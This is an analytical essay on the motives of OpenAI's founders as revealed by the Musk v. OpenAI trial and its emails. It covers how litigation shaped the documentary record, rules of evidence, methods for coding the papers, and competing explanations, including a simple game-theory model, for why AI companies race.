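At the trial, Musk argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Suppose, for illustration, that someone in Musk's position who sincerely held this principle would have had a 10% chance of founding a for-profit AI company, compared with 50% for someone who did not. Learning about xAI would then lower a 50% belief that Musk was sincere to about 17%. If a sincere Musk might have founded xAI reluctantly,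 because he thought no nonprofit could compete, the 10% could be 30%, and the belief would fall to about 38%.

Musk's other answers did not help him much. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pointed out that Musk had started no nonprofit since OpenAI, Musk said he thought he had already started one, "but they stole the charity". Asked whether xAI had open-sourced its advanced versions of the Grok chatbot, he replied, "No, but it will." He also admitted that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026), he tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the questioning.

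None of this rules out a sincere concern about AI. In a 2023 exchange, Altman called Musk his "hero" but said Musk's attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised, then added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". A reader's comment on *OpenAI Email Archives* suggests that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and think they can do it better than anyone else. Someone who believes that could fear AI, start a rival company and demand control of it without seeing a contradiction. This belief explains xAI better than pure altruism or greed does, but it is also consistent with almost anything an ambitious founder does.

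### The bid, the threat and the damages

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The board refused. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its plan to become a for-profit and preserved the charity's mission. OpenAI called the offer a sham intended to disrupt a competitor.

A high bid could have helped the charity by making it harder for OpenAI's investors to buy its assets cheaply. It could also have given Musk the control he failed to get in 2017, or at least made OpenAI's reorganisation slower and more expensive. His offer to withdraw the bid is some evidence that he wasn't seeking control. It doesn't count against rivalry as a motive, because stopping the reorganisation would also have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

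Two days before the trial, Musk made another approach, messaging Brockman about a possible settlement, according to an OpenAI court filing. Reuters' *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (2026) reports that Brockman suggested both sides drop their claims. Musk allegedly replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week, adding, "If you insist, so it will be."

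The Next Web differs from Reuters and Bloomberg in reporting that Brockman wanted Musk to drop only his claims against the individuals. The difference matters because Musk had more reason to be angry if the defendants were just trying to protect themselves. If Brockman offered to end the whole dispute, Musk could have refused on principle, since OpenAI would have kept its new structure. The threat fits personal hostility or an attempt to gain leverage much better than it fits concern for a charity. The jury never saw the threat because the judge applied the usual rule against using settlement talks as evidence.

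Earlier that month, Musk had asked that any damages, which could be up to $134 billion, go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. A plaintiff who wanted money would not do this, but Musk needed it less than almost anyone. He was already worth about $826 billion, by the Forbes estimate that California Insider cites. The request also made his case more attractive to a jury. His lawyers had good reason to expect that some jurors would think he was greedy, and one potential juror called him "greedy" during jury selection.

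Musk gave up the damages, but he still wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo earlier transactions, which would have seriously weakened xAI's rival. OpenAI's lawyers said this was his real purpose. Musk said the case was about protecting every American charity. Giving up the damages makes a financial motive unlikely, but both the mission and rivalry remain plausible explanations.

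The judge's best-known comment on the case came on 13 May, the last day of testimony about liability, before the jury entered the courtroom. Molo and Savitt were arguing over whether to correct a statement Molo had made while questioning Altman the day before. Molo said that Altman had clearly been lying and that it was "ironic" to focus on Molo's own words instead. Gonzalez Rogers cut him off: "This entire trial is a giant irony." She was stopping an argument between lawyers and did not explain what she meant, so the remark may not have been a judgment on two sides that each accused the other of chasing money and power.

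## How does a lawsuit shape the record it leaves?

A founder's statement became public only if someone wrote it down, a lawyer found it, and one side wanted it published. Even then, a company or a judge could black out parts of it, and most people saw only the sentence a journalist quoted. Each stage removed material, usually for reasons unrelated to the founders' motives.

### What the founders did not write down

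On 17 December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware, but added that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". He may have been worried about leaks, although in the same message he disclosed that he was negotiating to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Three months later OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, so the conversation missing from the emails was about the funding and hardware that the company was meant to provide.

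The founders sometimes moved discussions off email. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that he had "a structural idea" for getting exclusive access to Cerebras's chips and that it was "best to discuss on a call". Nine days later Musk wrote that he had "a tentative game plan" for OpenAI, but he didn't describe it and asked to talk at the weekend. The emails often show what led up to a decision and how people reacted to it, but not the conversation in which they made it.

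Zilis's summaries fill some of these gaps, but they are second-hand. She called her message of 28 August 2017 a "distillation of that random walk of a conversation". She arranged what Brockman and Sutskever had said into seven questions and added her own opinion that Brockman was wrong to want equal shares. The order and emphasis are therefore hers, including the word "non-negotiable". In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Gonzalez Rogers called Zilis a "conduit between Musk and OpenAI" and let the defence raise Zilis's relationship with Musk because it affected her credibility.

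Emails also don't show the writer's circumstances. OpenAI's lawyers said that "a lot of significant communications" took place while Musk was at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). In 2017 the festival opened on 27 August, so Musk may have been there when he received Zilis's seven questions and, seven minutes later, dismissed them as "very annoying". If so, his reply is weaker evidence of what he thought about a limit on his control.

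### What discovery covered

Discovery reaches only documents that are relevant to the legal claims and under a party's control, and the two sides fought over both conditions. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce documents about Altman's brief dismissal and about alleged conflicts of interest. Musk had to produce email from the companies he runs, according to Mealey's *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025). The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) reached the same result in the separate suit there, because Musk controls his accounts at Tesla and SpaceX. If company accounts had been exempt, he could have kept messages out of discovery by sending them from a work address.

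Lawyers usually find documents by searching for agreed words, which works badly for casual messages. A search for "OpenAI", "Musk" or "nonprofit" would miss the September 2017 text about Musk's shares, which reads "he sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". Swift (2025) reports in *Musk texts face close US court scrutiny after OpenAI cites 'paltry' production* that a judge found Musk's production of texts with Zilis and his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, insufficient. She took the rare step of ordering the three to search all the messages between them.

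People outside the lawsuit had less reason to cooperate. OpenAI wanted documents from Meta because Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg about financing his 2025 bid, but Meta called the request "overly burdensome", Fortune (2026) reported. Giving a document to the other side also does not make it public. In March 2026, the judge in the New York copyright case ordered OpenAI to give Brockman's journal to the authors and newspapers suing it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), but the order gave no one else access.

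The best-known emails are also skewed toward Musk's correspondence. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, every message from May 2015 to March 2018 was sent or received by Musk or someone who worked for him. The emails Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote among themselves are almost entirely missing. Readers mostly see the three men writing to their largest donor, when they had the most reason to sound devoted to the mission and worried about Google.

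### What reached the courtroom

*Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gave each side 24 hours to present its case, including opening and closing arguments. The lawyers could use only exhibits on lists they had already submitted, and had to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. A document therefore became public this way only if a lawyer thought it was worth some of those hours.

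The lawyers chose documents to prove legal points that often had little to do with motive. OpenAI's (2025) motion for summary judgment devotes about ten of its 24 pages to arguing that Musk had no right to sue over the charity, partly because he had given his money through intermediaries. About one page addresses whether anyone had made him a false promise.

Gonzalez Rogers also restricted what witnesses could discuss. She let Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and Musk's expert witness, testify that AI is powerful and carries substantial risks, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic, because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. Before the testimony began, she told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (The Business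 Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*).

The founders had written about extinction and dictatorship, but the lawyers questioned them under oath mainly about money, promises and control. That focus was reasonable in a trial about a charity, but it distorts the record for anyone studying motives. Someone who counted the subjects in the transcript would underestimate how much the founders had worried about AI.

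Mistakes also affected the record. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that Musk's lawyers opened the door to evidence about his $97.4 billion bid by failing to object to a document during his cross-examination.

### Different versions of the same email

The copies of the emails that OpenAI posted in December 2024 differ from those in *OpenAI Email Archives*, and some of the differences affect what a reader would infer.

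| Document | OpenAI's post | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
|---|---|---|
| Three replies to "Honest Thoughts" | All at 2:17 p.m. on 20 September 2017 | 2:17 p.m., 3:08 p.m. and 9:17 a.m. the next day |
| Recipients of "Honest Thoughts" | Musk, Altman, Brockman | Also Zilis and Musk's aide Sam Teller |
| The commitment Brockman and Sutskever were about to make | "(even the non-solicit agreement)" | "given the non-solicit agreement" |
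| Text about Musk wanting 50 to 60% | Zilis wrote it | Brockman wrote it |
| Brockman's suggested board members, January 2018 | Six hidden names | Six hidden names, one with a comment about Hassabis |

If the later times are right, Altman waited 19 hours before saying he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, long enough to consider what Musk needed to hear. The identical times are probably a copying error. OpenAI's post also gives the same time, 1:18 p.m., for Brockman's three-step plan of July 2017 and Musk's reply.

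The list of recipients may help to explain Musk's anger, because two of his own employees received the email in which Brockman and Sutskever warned that he could become a dictator. The change from "even" to "given" is smaller, but it affects how we understand Brockman and Sutskever's motives. With "even", they were ready to accept the non-solicit agreement along with everything else, whereas with "given", the agreement may have been why they hesitated.

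Brockman's comment about Hassabis is evidence of rivalry. He noted that one candidate ran the Partnership on AI, an industry body "originally created by Demis to steal OpenAI's thunder". OpenAI's post marks only a hidden name at that point, so a reader would not suspect that a remark about a competitor was also missing. OpenAI also hid Hassabis's name in Musk's December 2018 line about who held humanity's future, but left "Demis" visible in "Honest Thoughts". Directly below Brockman's plan to turn the nonprofit into a for-profit and then a government project, a black bar covers several lines in which he might have given his reasons.

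*OpenAI Email Archives* is a volunteer's compilation and may contain errors of its own. The court exhibit is the version to check for any argument that depends on a time, a recipient or a single word.

### What the press quoted

Journalists had to select from documents that lawyers had already selected. At the pretrial hearing of 13 March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers spent four hours on about twenty motions and other business, with only "passing references" to ketamine and Burning Man, according to Local News Matters. Bloomberg Government put Musk's alleged ketamine use in its headline. The Verge singled out "eyebrow-raising communications" from discovery, such as emails between Altman and Sutskever and entries from Brockman's diary. Readers who rely on such coverage will mostly see the most startling documents.

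Reports can also attribute a lawyer's words to someone else. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk of an existential disaster at 1 to 3% a year for ten years, or about 10 to 26% in total. In her order, the judge recorded Musk's confirmation that Russell had cited the probabilities without adopting them as his own.

Some reporters added context. Fortune (2026) quoted Brockman's lines about "the billions" and a "very nasty fight", then cited a specialist in nonprofit law who said it was hard to see fraud without an explicit promise. That comment helps with the legal question, but it doesn't show what Brockman wanted.

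### What two opponents can correct

A collection of documents chosen by two opposing sides is more reliable than one chosen by either side alone. When Musk's lawyers cut a sentence short, OpenAI had a reason to publish the rest, as it did with parts of Brockman's journal. Musk's lawyers or the judge could also supply what OpenAI left out. This works if one side benefits from the missing material, has a copy and is free to publish it.

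But having two opposing sides does not make the collection representative. Suppose Musk's lawyers had time to show the jury five journal entries in which Brockman mentioned personal wealth. They would have shown five whether he had written 20 such entries or 200. The number of quotations depends on the length of the trial, so we cannot infer from it how often he thought about money.

The most damaging quotation from Brockman's journal is more informative than the number of damaging quotations. Musk's lawyers had hundreds of pages of the journal and a strong incentive to find a line in which Brockman dismissed the mission as a sham. They would almost certainly have used such a line, so the fact that they didn't is some evidence that he wrote none in those pages, though he could have thought it or said it aloud.

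Neither side had much reason to reveal facts that would hurt both. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of lying about their plans for the nonprofit, so his lawyers had good reason to look for early signs that those two were insincere. But Musk and Altman have both said publicly that OpenAI was created to develop AI safely for humanity's benefit, as The Business Standard noted. A document suggesting that all four founders, Musk included, had exaggerated their idealism in 2015 would have embarrassed both sides, so their agreement is weak evidence that this was OpenAI's original purpose.

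People who were not parties to the lawsuit had no lawyers choosing documents for them. The founders discuss Hassabis as a possible dictator, but he could not submit DeepMind's emails in reply. Some of OpenAI's safety staff objected to the coin offering in January 2018, but the published emails include only Altman's one-line summary of their "concerns" to Musk. Sutskever was a witness but not a defendant, so he had no legal team of his own choosing which of his messages to show the jury.

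### The rules of evidence

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. American courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the absent speaker. But Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for an opponent's own words, so Musk could use Brockman's journal against Brockman, and OpenAI could use Musk's emails against Musk.

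The rule does not let people introduce their own past statements in their favour. If OpenAI wanted the jury to accept a flattering line from Brockman's journal as true, it needed another exception. Rule 803(3) covers statements about the speaker's state of mind at the time, including motive, but generally not later memories of it. Damaging lines therefore reach a jury more easily than flattering ones, so a trial record tends to make everyone look worse.

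Second-hand notes are harder to use as evidence. Zilis's summary of 22 September 2017 reports what Altman told her. His words count as an opponent's statement if Musk offers them against him, but Musk's lawyers also had to justify using her written report of them, or ask her about the conversation in person.

A second rule, Rule 106, deals with partial quotation. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury also hear, at the same time, any other part that in fairness belongs with it. Since 2023 it can do so even if the added part would otherwise be hearsay. If Musk's lawyers read out "it was a lie", OpenAI could ask for the sentences around it. The rule does not admit a whole journal to explain one line, and it does not apply to blog posts or news stories, where most people saw these quotations.

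The hearsay rule also excluded statements by some people who had no stake in the verdict. Gonzalez Rogers kept out a former OpenAI executive's 2024 posts about why he had left the company. She barred testimony that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's dismissal, but let Musk's lawyers use Helen Toner's answers about an *Economist* article that Toner had co-written. Historians can still use the excluded material, which is public, but with more caution because nobody questioned its writers under oath.

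### Lessons from antitrust cases

Lawyers in competition cases have argued for decades about "hot documents", internal messages in which executives boast of crushing a rival. In *Hot Docs vs. Cold Economics* (2005), Geoffrey Manne and Marcellus Williamson argued that courts and regulators trust these messages too much. Managers use words like "market" and "dominate" loosely, and often exaggerate to impress a boss or motivate a sales team. Their language may reveal little about whether the company can harm competition.

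The best-known judicial statement of this view is a 1989 opinion by Frank Easterbrook in a case between egg producers. Smaller producers accused Rose Acre Farms of selling below cost to destroy them, and had evidence that it had threatened to run a competitor out of business. A jury sided with them, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeals court agreed. Easterbrook wrote that lawyers search business records for "tidbits" that will sound aggressive to a jury. Every vigorous competitor wants to take its rivals' customers, so proof of that wish does not distinguish illegal conduct from ordinary competition.

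An argument on the other side comes from a 1918 Supreme Court opinion, in which Louis Brandeis wrote that knowing what people intended can help a court interpret facts and predict consequences. Messages written at the time are also often more reliable than explanations executives prepare for trial.

Easterbrook's main objection applies only in part to the OpenAI papers. He thought intent was a poor guide to economic effects, but a reader of the founders' emails wants to know about motive itself. His point about common language does apply. Almost any competitive founder might write something like Musk's warning that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind", so it barely helps a reader distinguish a founder who feared for humanity from one who hated losing. Brockman's prediction that Musk would "correctly" accuse him of dishonesty is more informative because it is much less ordinary.

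### The ExxonMobil papers

Research on ExxonMobil offers a more systematic way to read a company's documents. After journalists published internal papers about climate change in 2015, the company accused them of cherry-picking and invited the public to read all the documents. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017). They collected 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid opinion pieces in *The New York Times*. They coded each one for its position on whether climate change was real and caused by humans.

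By their count, 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists acknowledged that it was, compared with 12% of the company's newspaper advertorials. Of the advertorials, 81% expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil accused Supran and Oreskes of cherry-picking too. It objected to their choice of advertorials and to their treating Exxon and Mobil as one company, since the two merged only in 1999. In 2020 the researchers replied that they had analysed the documents the company had told people to read. They also analysed more advertorials, examined the companies separately, and reported that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

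The study's best protection against selection bias was that it compared documents from different sources. Journalists had uncovered many of the internal papers, while the company had supplied the list of scientific publications, yet the two groups gave nearly the same result. Selection could explain the gap between them and the advertorials only if both groups were heavily biased.

### How to code the OpenAI papers

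A similar study of the OpenAI papers would need to start with a list of everything the two sides exchanged in discovery, including documents that neither published. Without it, researchers could describe the public collection but not estimate how often the founders wrote about money or safety. They would also need one authoritative copy of each message, with its time and recipients, and a record of who released it. If Musk's and OpenAI's releases showed the same pattern, selection would be a less likely explanation for it.

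Coding would be harder than in the ExxonMobil study, where it was fairly clear from the text whether a document accepted that humans cause climate change. Here, a sentence such as "we need to do what it takes to get the top talent" could express any of the four motives. Coders should therefore first record what the writer said, to whom, and whether he lost anything by saying it, and infer the motive later. They should work without knowing who wrote a document or which side released it, so that their opinion of Musk or Altman does not affect the result.

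At least two people should code every message, and the researchers should correct their rate of agreement for chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 85% of messages about whether the writer mentions money, and each answers "no" 80% of the time. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is then only 0.17 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.53, which is too low to support fine distinctions between founders.

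Researchers would probably learn the most by comparing audiences, as in the ExxonMobil study, to test whether each founder gave the same reasons to recruits, journalists, Musk and himself. The published papers already contain a fair number of examples for the first three audiences, but only Brockman is known to have kept a journal.

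## Do the emails explain why AI companies race?

Commentators have used the OpenAI documents to explain the AI industry as a whole. Several companies are trying to build more capable AI as fast as they can, partly because the others are, and the founders' correspondence is a rare private record of how one of these companies started. Writers on the emails and the trial have offered four explanations for the race: founders may believe that AGI is coming and must not fall into the wrong hands, competition may leave them little choice, they may want profit, or they may want status and power. Several of these could be true at once, and a founder may enter the race for one reason and stay in it for another.

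### Four explanations

The founders seem to have believed that AGI might come soon. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a July 2017 email in which Sutskever wrote that in "as little as four years" an overnight experiment might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He allowed another two to four years for finding the right algorithm. He was asking for money in the same email, which gave him a reason to be optimistic. But in April 2018 Zilis relayed Altman's report that OpenAI's Dota program was improving so fast that some of the staff worried AGI was closer than they had thought. If Altman described them accurately, they believed this among themselves, when they weren't trying to persuade a donor.

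Altman's public writing from 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, also fits this explanation. In a blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Transformer, writing about the emails that Musk released in 2024, took Altman's first message to Musk as a sign that Altman worried Google would develop such AI first.

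The founders' beliefs about AGI explain their urgency better than their decision to build it. Someone who thinks AGI may soon kill everyone could campaign against it instead. The journalist Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she says that people who expect AGI to bring utopia and people who expect it to destroy humanity both conclude that they must be the ones to control it. If opposite expectations lead to the same decision, something else must be contributing, such as confidence in one's own judgment.

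Other writers put more weight on competitive pressure. Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness, told the jury about winner-take-all pressure around AGI and a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*. On this view, any company in OpenAI's position would have hurried regardless of what its founders wanted.

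Brockman's email of 31 January 2018 is probably the best support for the structural view. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". He also proposed growing OpenAI from 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later. He saw the danger of a race and still thought OpenAI had to expand to stay in it. However, he was answering a donor who had just told him that OpenAI was failing, so he had good reason to sound principled and ambitious.

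Investors may have felt the same pressure. In March 2018 Zilis reported that four or five large companies seemed willing to accept a capped return "just for access reasons". They apparently worried more about being left without the technology than about the profit on their shares, though access could also have been worth a lot of money.

A 2026 dispute shows how competition can undercut one company's restraint. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because the company wanted to restrict military uses of its AI. Axios reported that rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused. But this kind of pressure acts on companies that already exist. In 2015, Altman and Musk had no AI laboratory to protect, and no competitor was forcing them to start one.

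Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI governance organisation the Future of Life Institute, is among those who blame money. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), he called the trial an example of "the corrupting influence of large piles of money". Brockman's journal and the admission in "Honest Thoughts" support his view. So does Karpathy's January 2018 warning that investors in a for-profit OpenAI "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". If Karpathy was right, the pursuit of profit could speed up a race even if the founders did not want to be rich.

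Profit is a less convincing explanation for how the race began. In *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, O'Brien (2026) reports testimony from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that most people at Microsoft were "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims before ChatGPT. Founders who mainly wanted to get rich had safer choices. By 2026, the business professor Karan Girotra told O'Brien, AI had become a "traditional investment in something we know works". Profit therefore probably explains more of the race since ChatGPT than before it.

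Aguirre also blamed power. He doubted that "love of humanity is driving any of this" and told Axios, "It's power." Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI's future depends on a very small group of powerful people "and their personal rivalries". The 2017 fight over control is the obvious evidence for both views.

In December 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI reminded him of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. He blamed "the ego of Bezos" for Bezos's failure to see this. A little over four years later, Musk founded xAI and entered the AI race from far behind. He may have had better reasons than pride, but his remark about Bezos makes it harder to dismiss pride as a motive.

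Hao thinks even OpenAI's mission served ambition. She says Altman chose a nonprofit with a compelling purpose because he had started late and could not match Google's capital. She quotes a line he cited on his blog in 2013, "the most successful people build religions". The emails confirm that the mission helped with recruiting. But Altman proposed the nonprofit in his first message to Musk, before he had a team to hire. He was trying to win Musk over, so he may have meant it sincerely or may just have been making a good pitch.

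### "If it's going to happen anyway"

In that message of 25 May 2015, Altman argued that nobody could stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. This conclusion follows only if someone will build AGI whatever the founder does, the result depends on who builds it, the founder is likely to handle it better than his rival would, and his joining in does more good than harm. Altman asserted the first of these claims and took the other three for granted.

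His claim was about humanity, but the argument depends on what a particular rival would do, and when. Even if someone was bound to build AGI eventually, Google might have been decades away, which would have left time for other plans. Altman already had one. In June 2015 he proposed to Musk that a "regulation letter" be held back until the laboratory was under way, and then published with a message about the constraints the world needed. A letter from people building AI might have had more influence, but the plan also meant asking for rules after they had joined the competition.

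Any competitor can make the same argument by putting itself in the place of "us". Hao compares this to the way empires justified themselves. In *Decolonizing the Future*, she told Hendrix (2025) that the British claimed to be better than the Dutch, and the French claimed to be better than the British. If five companies each believe that they would handle AGI better than the other four, at least four of them are wrong. A founder who knows only that his company is one of the five should put his chance of being right at 20% at most.

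Brockman and Sutskever raised this difficulty in 2017, when they told Musk that he could become the kind of dictator he feared Hassabis would be. Gonzalez Rogers made a similar point to the lawyers at the trial. She suspected that a number of people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", Axios reported.

The same argument can also be made about a different rival. In July 2017 Musk wrote of China, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." American companies still use this reason, and The Diplomat's *Why AI Companies Are Modern Day Empires* (2025) describes them invoking China as "the evil empire" to justify gathering more talent and labour. Hao argues that American export controls on chips, meant to keep China behind, led Chinese companies to build comparable models with far less computing power.

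Founders who act on the argument can also make AGI harder to stop. On OpenAI's launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind might "go to war over this" to compete for the staff OpenAI was hiring, and both sides had reason to pay more. OpenAI's research also helped DeepMind, which Google owns. In July 2017, six months before Karpathy warned that open research might help Google, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures parkour and had acknowledged this in its papers.

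OpenAI's results then brought in more money and more competitors. Microsoft wanted a way to compete with Google in AI research, and OpenAI gave it one. Seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI. In 2015 Altman assumed someone would build AGI whatever he did. By 2026 that was much more plausible, partly because of what he and his co-founders had done.

Hao goes further and says OpenAI started the race. She told Hendrix that DeepMind had talked about AGI but "didn't approach this as a race" or think AGI needed enormous scale. In a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a reader blames Musk in particular for following his "combative and entrepreneurial instincts" when DeepMind had no real competition.

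The emails only partly support Hao's account. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain already had far more GPUs than OpenAI in July 2017, and he wrote that Google had recently used about a hundred times the normal computing power to design a single system. Google was therefore working at great scale before OpenAI could. His description of DeepMind fits Hao's account better, because he believed that it gave each researcher only 50 GPUs for exploratory work and that Google Brain's experiments used up its quotas. These were a competitor's estimates, but they suggest that OpenAI sped up a race that would probably have happened in some form.

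After the verdict, the law professor Carl Tobias told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI would probably continue "even if it isn't OpenAI". That is a reasonable view of 2026, but it doesn't show that Altman was right in 2015, because several of the companies that would carry on might not exist if he had never founded OpenAI.

### How a founder could race without greed

A simple example shows how a founder could accept Altman's argument without wanting money. Suppose he gives a value of 8 to a world where nobody builds AGI and 2 to a world where only his rival builds it. He values entering the race at 5, whatever the rival does. If p is the chance that the rival builds AGI, then:

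value of staying out = 8 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 8 − 6p

Entering is worth 5 and staying out is worth 8 − 6p, so entering is better when p is greater than one half. If the rival has a 70% chance, staying out is worth 3.8, so the founder enters, even though he would have preferred that nobody build AGI.

Now suppose the rival values the outcomes the same way. If both stay out, each gets 8, and if both enter, each gets 5. Each would stay out if he were confident that the other would, but each enters if he thinks the other probably will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a promise that both founders could trust would be enough to prevent the race. Such trust would not be enough in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by competing even if he knows that the other will hold back.

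Such a promise becomes harder to arrange as the number of competitors grows. If seven laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of building AGI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A founder who feared all seven equally would enter the race, even though each laboratory would probably fail.

Motives affect the decision by changing the values. Suppose another founder also wants wealth or fame, so he values entering at 7. He enters when the rival's chance is greater than one sixth.

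| Chance that the rival builds AGI | Value of staying out | Founder who values entering at 5 | Founder who also wants wealth or fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 40% | 5.6 | Stays out | Enters |
| 70% | 3.8 | Enters | Enters |

When the rival's chance is 40%, the ambitious founder enters because of both the competition and his desire for wealth or fame. He would stay out without that desire, or if the rival's chance fell to 10%. At 70% both founders enter, so proof that one of them wanted money would not show that money changed the decision.

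The founder's opinion of his rival also matters. If he valued a world where only the rival built AGI at 4 rather than 2, he would enter only when the rival's chance was above 75%. Musk's belief that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" could therefore have made him more willing to race, even without new information about its progress.

The example leaves out the founder's effect on his rival. Two companies in a hurry may be less careful than one, so suppose that entering is worth 5 if the rival fails but only 3 if it succeeds. If the rival has an 80% chance of success whether or not the founder enters, entering is worth 3.4 and staying out 3.2, so he should enter. But if his entry makes the rival certain to succeed, entering is worth only 3, and he should stay out. Altman did not mention this possibility in his first message to Musk.

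The example also ignores the risk of entering and achieving nothing, and other options, such as campaigning for regulation or working with the rival. It also takes the values the founder assigns as given. When he decides that his own AGI would be worth 5 and his rival's 2, he is judging his own character against someone else's. A vain founder could get those numbers badly wrong and still believe he was acting for humanity.

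### Can OpenAI's founders stand for the others?

There seems to be no comparable public collection of private papers from the founders of DeepMind, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic and xAI also both have founders who came from OpenAI, so the four companies are not independent cases. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI talk about AGI in similar ways, their founders may have learned to do so from the same colleagues.

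DeepMind is the most useful comparison because it came first. Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Demis Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis knew he was speaking for a book and already knew how events had turned out, so his account resembles the founders' testimony more than their emails.

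*Book review*, the LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, describes a shortage of money at DeepMind much like OpenAI's. Peter Thiel had backed DeepMind in 2010 but stopped by late 2012, partly because it had become too expensive. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising and sold the company in 2014. He gave up a good deal of control to get resources and time for research, whereas in 2017 Musk preferred having no for-profit company to having one that limited his power. The two founders faced similar financial pressure but made different choices, which suggests that their motives differed.

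The reviewer sees two conflicting ambitions in Hassabis. Hassabis wants to understand reality as a pure scientist, but he also identifies with Ender Wiggin, a science-fiction hero, and wants to play a pivotal part in history. The second ambition resembles the desire for status and power. None of the four explanations includes scientific curiosity, which could keep a researcher working even without rivals.

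Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave curiosity as his reason. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was building systems he expected people to use as weapons, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery "is simply too sweet", according to The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are*. Some of OpenAI's emails hint at the same feeling. In June 2017, for example, Sutskever told Musk that training AI programs against one another was "magical". Commentators may overlook such remarks because they did little to help either side in the lawsuit.

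There is some evidence that Hassabis also feels trapped by competition. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said in his deposition that Hassabis had expressed concern about being in a race "that they couldn't pull out of". Russell was summarizing a private conversation, and he was appearing for Musk. The belief is also convenient for the head of a leading laboratory, because it makes him less responsible for continuing. But the remark fits the structural explanation, and Hassabis apparently did not make it to win over the public.

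There is less private evidence about Anthropic. According to a person present, quoted by The Information, a director suggested a charm offensive about AI's benefits, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea because "the stakes here are more existential". If the report is accurate, Amodei was turning down favourable publicity, which is better evidence of what he believes than a speech would be. But grave warnings also set Anthropic apart from its competitors. In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three continued to build AI afterwards.

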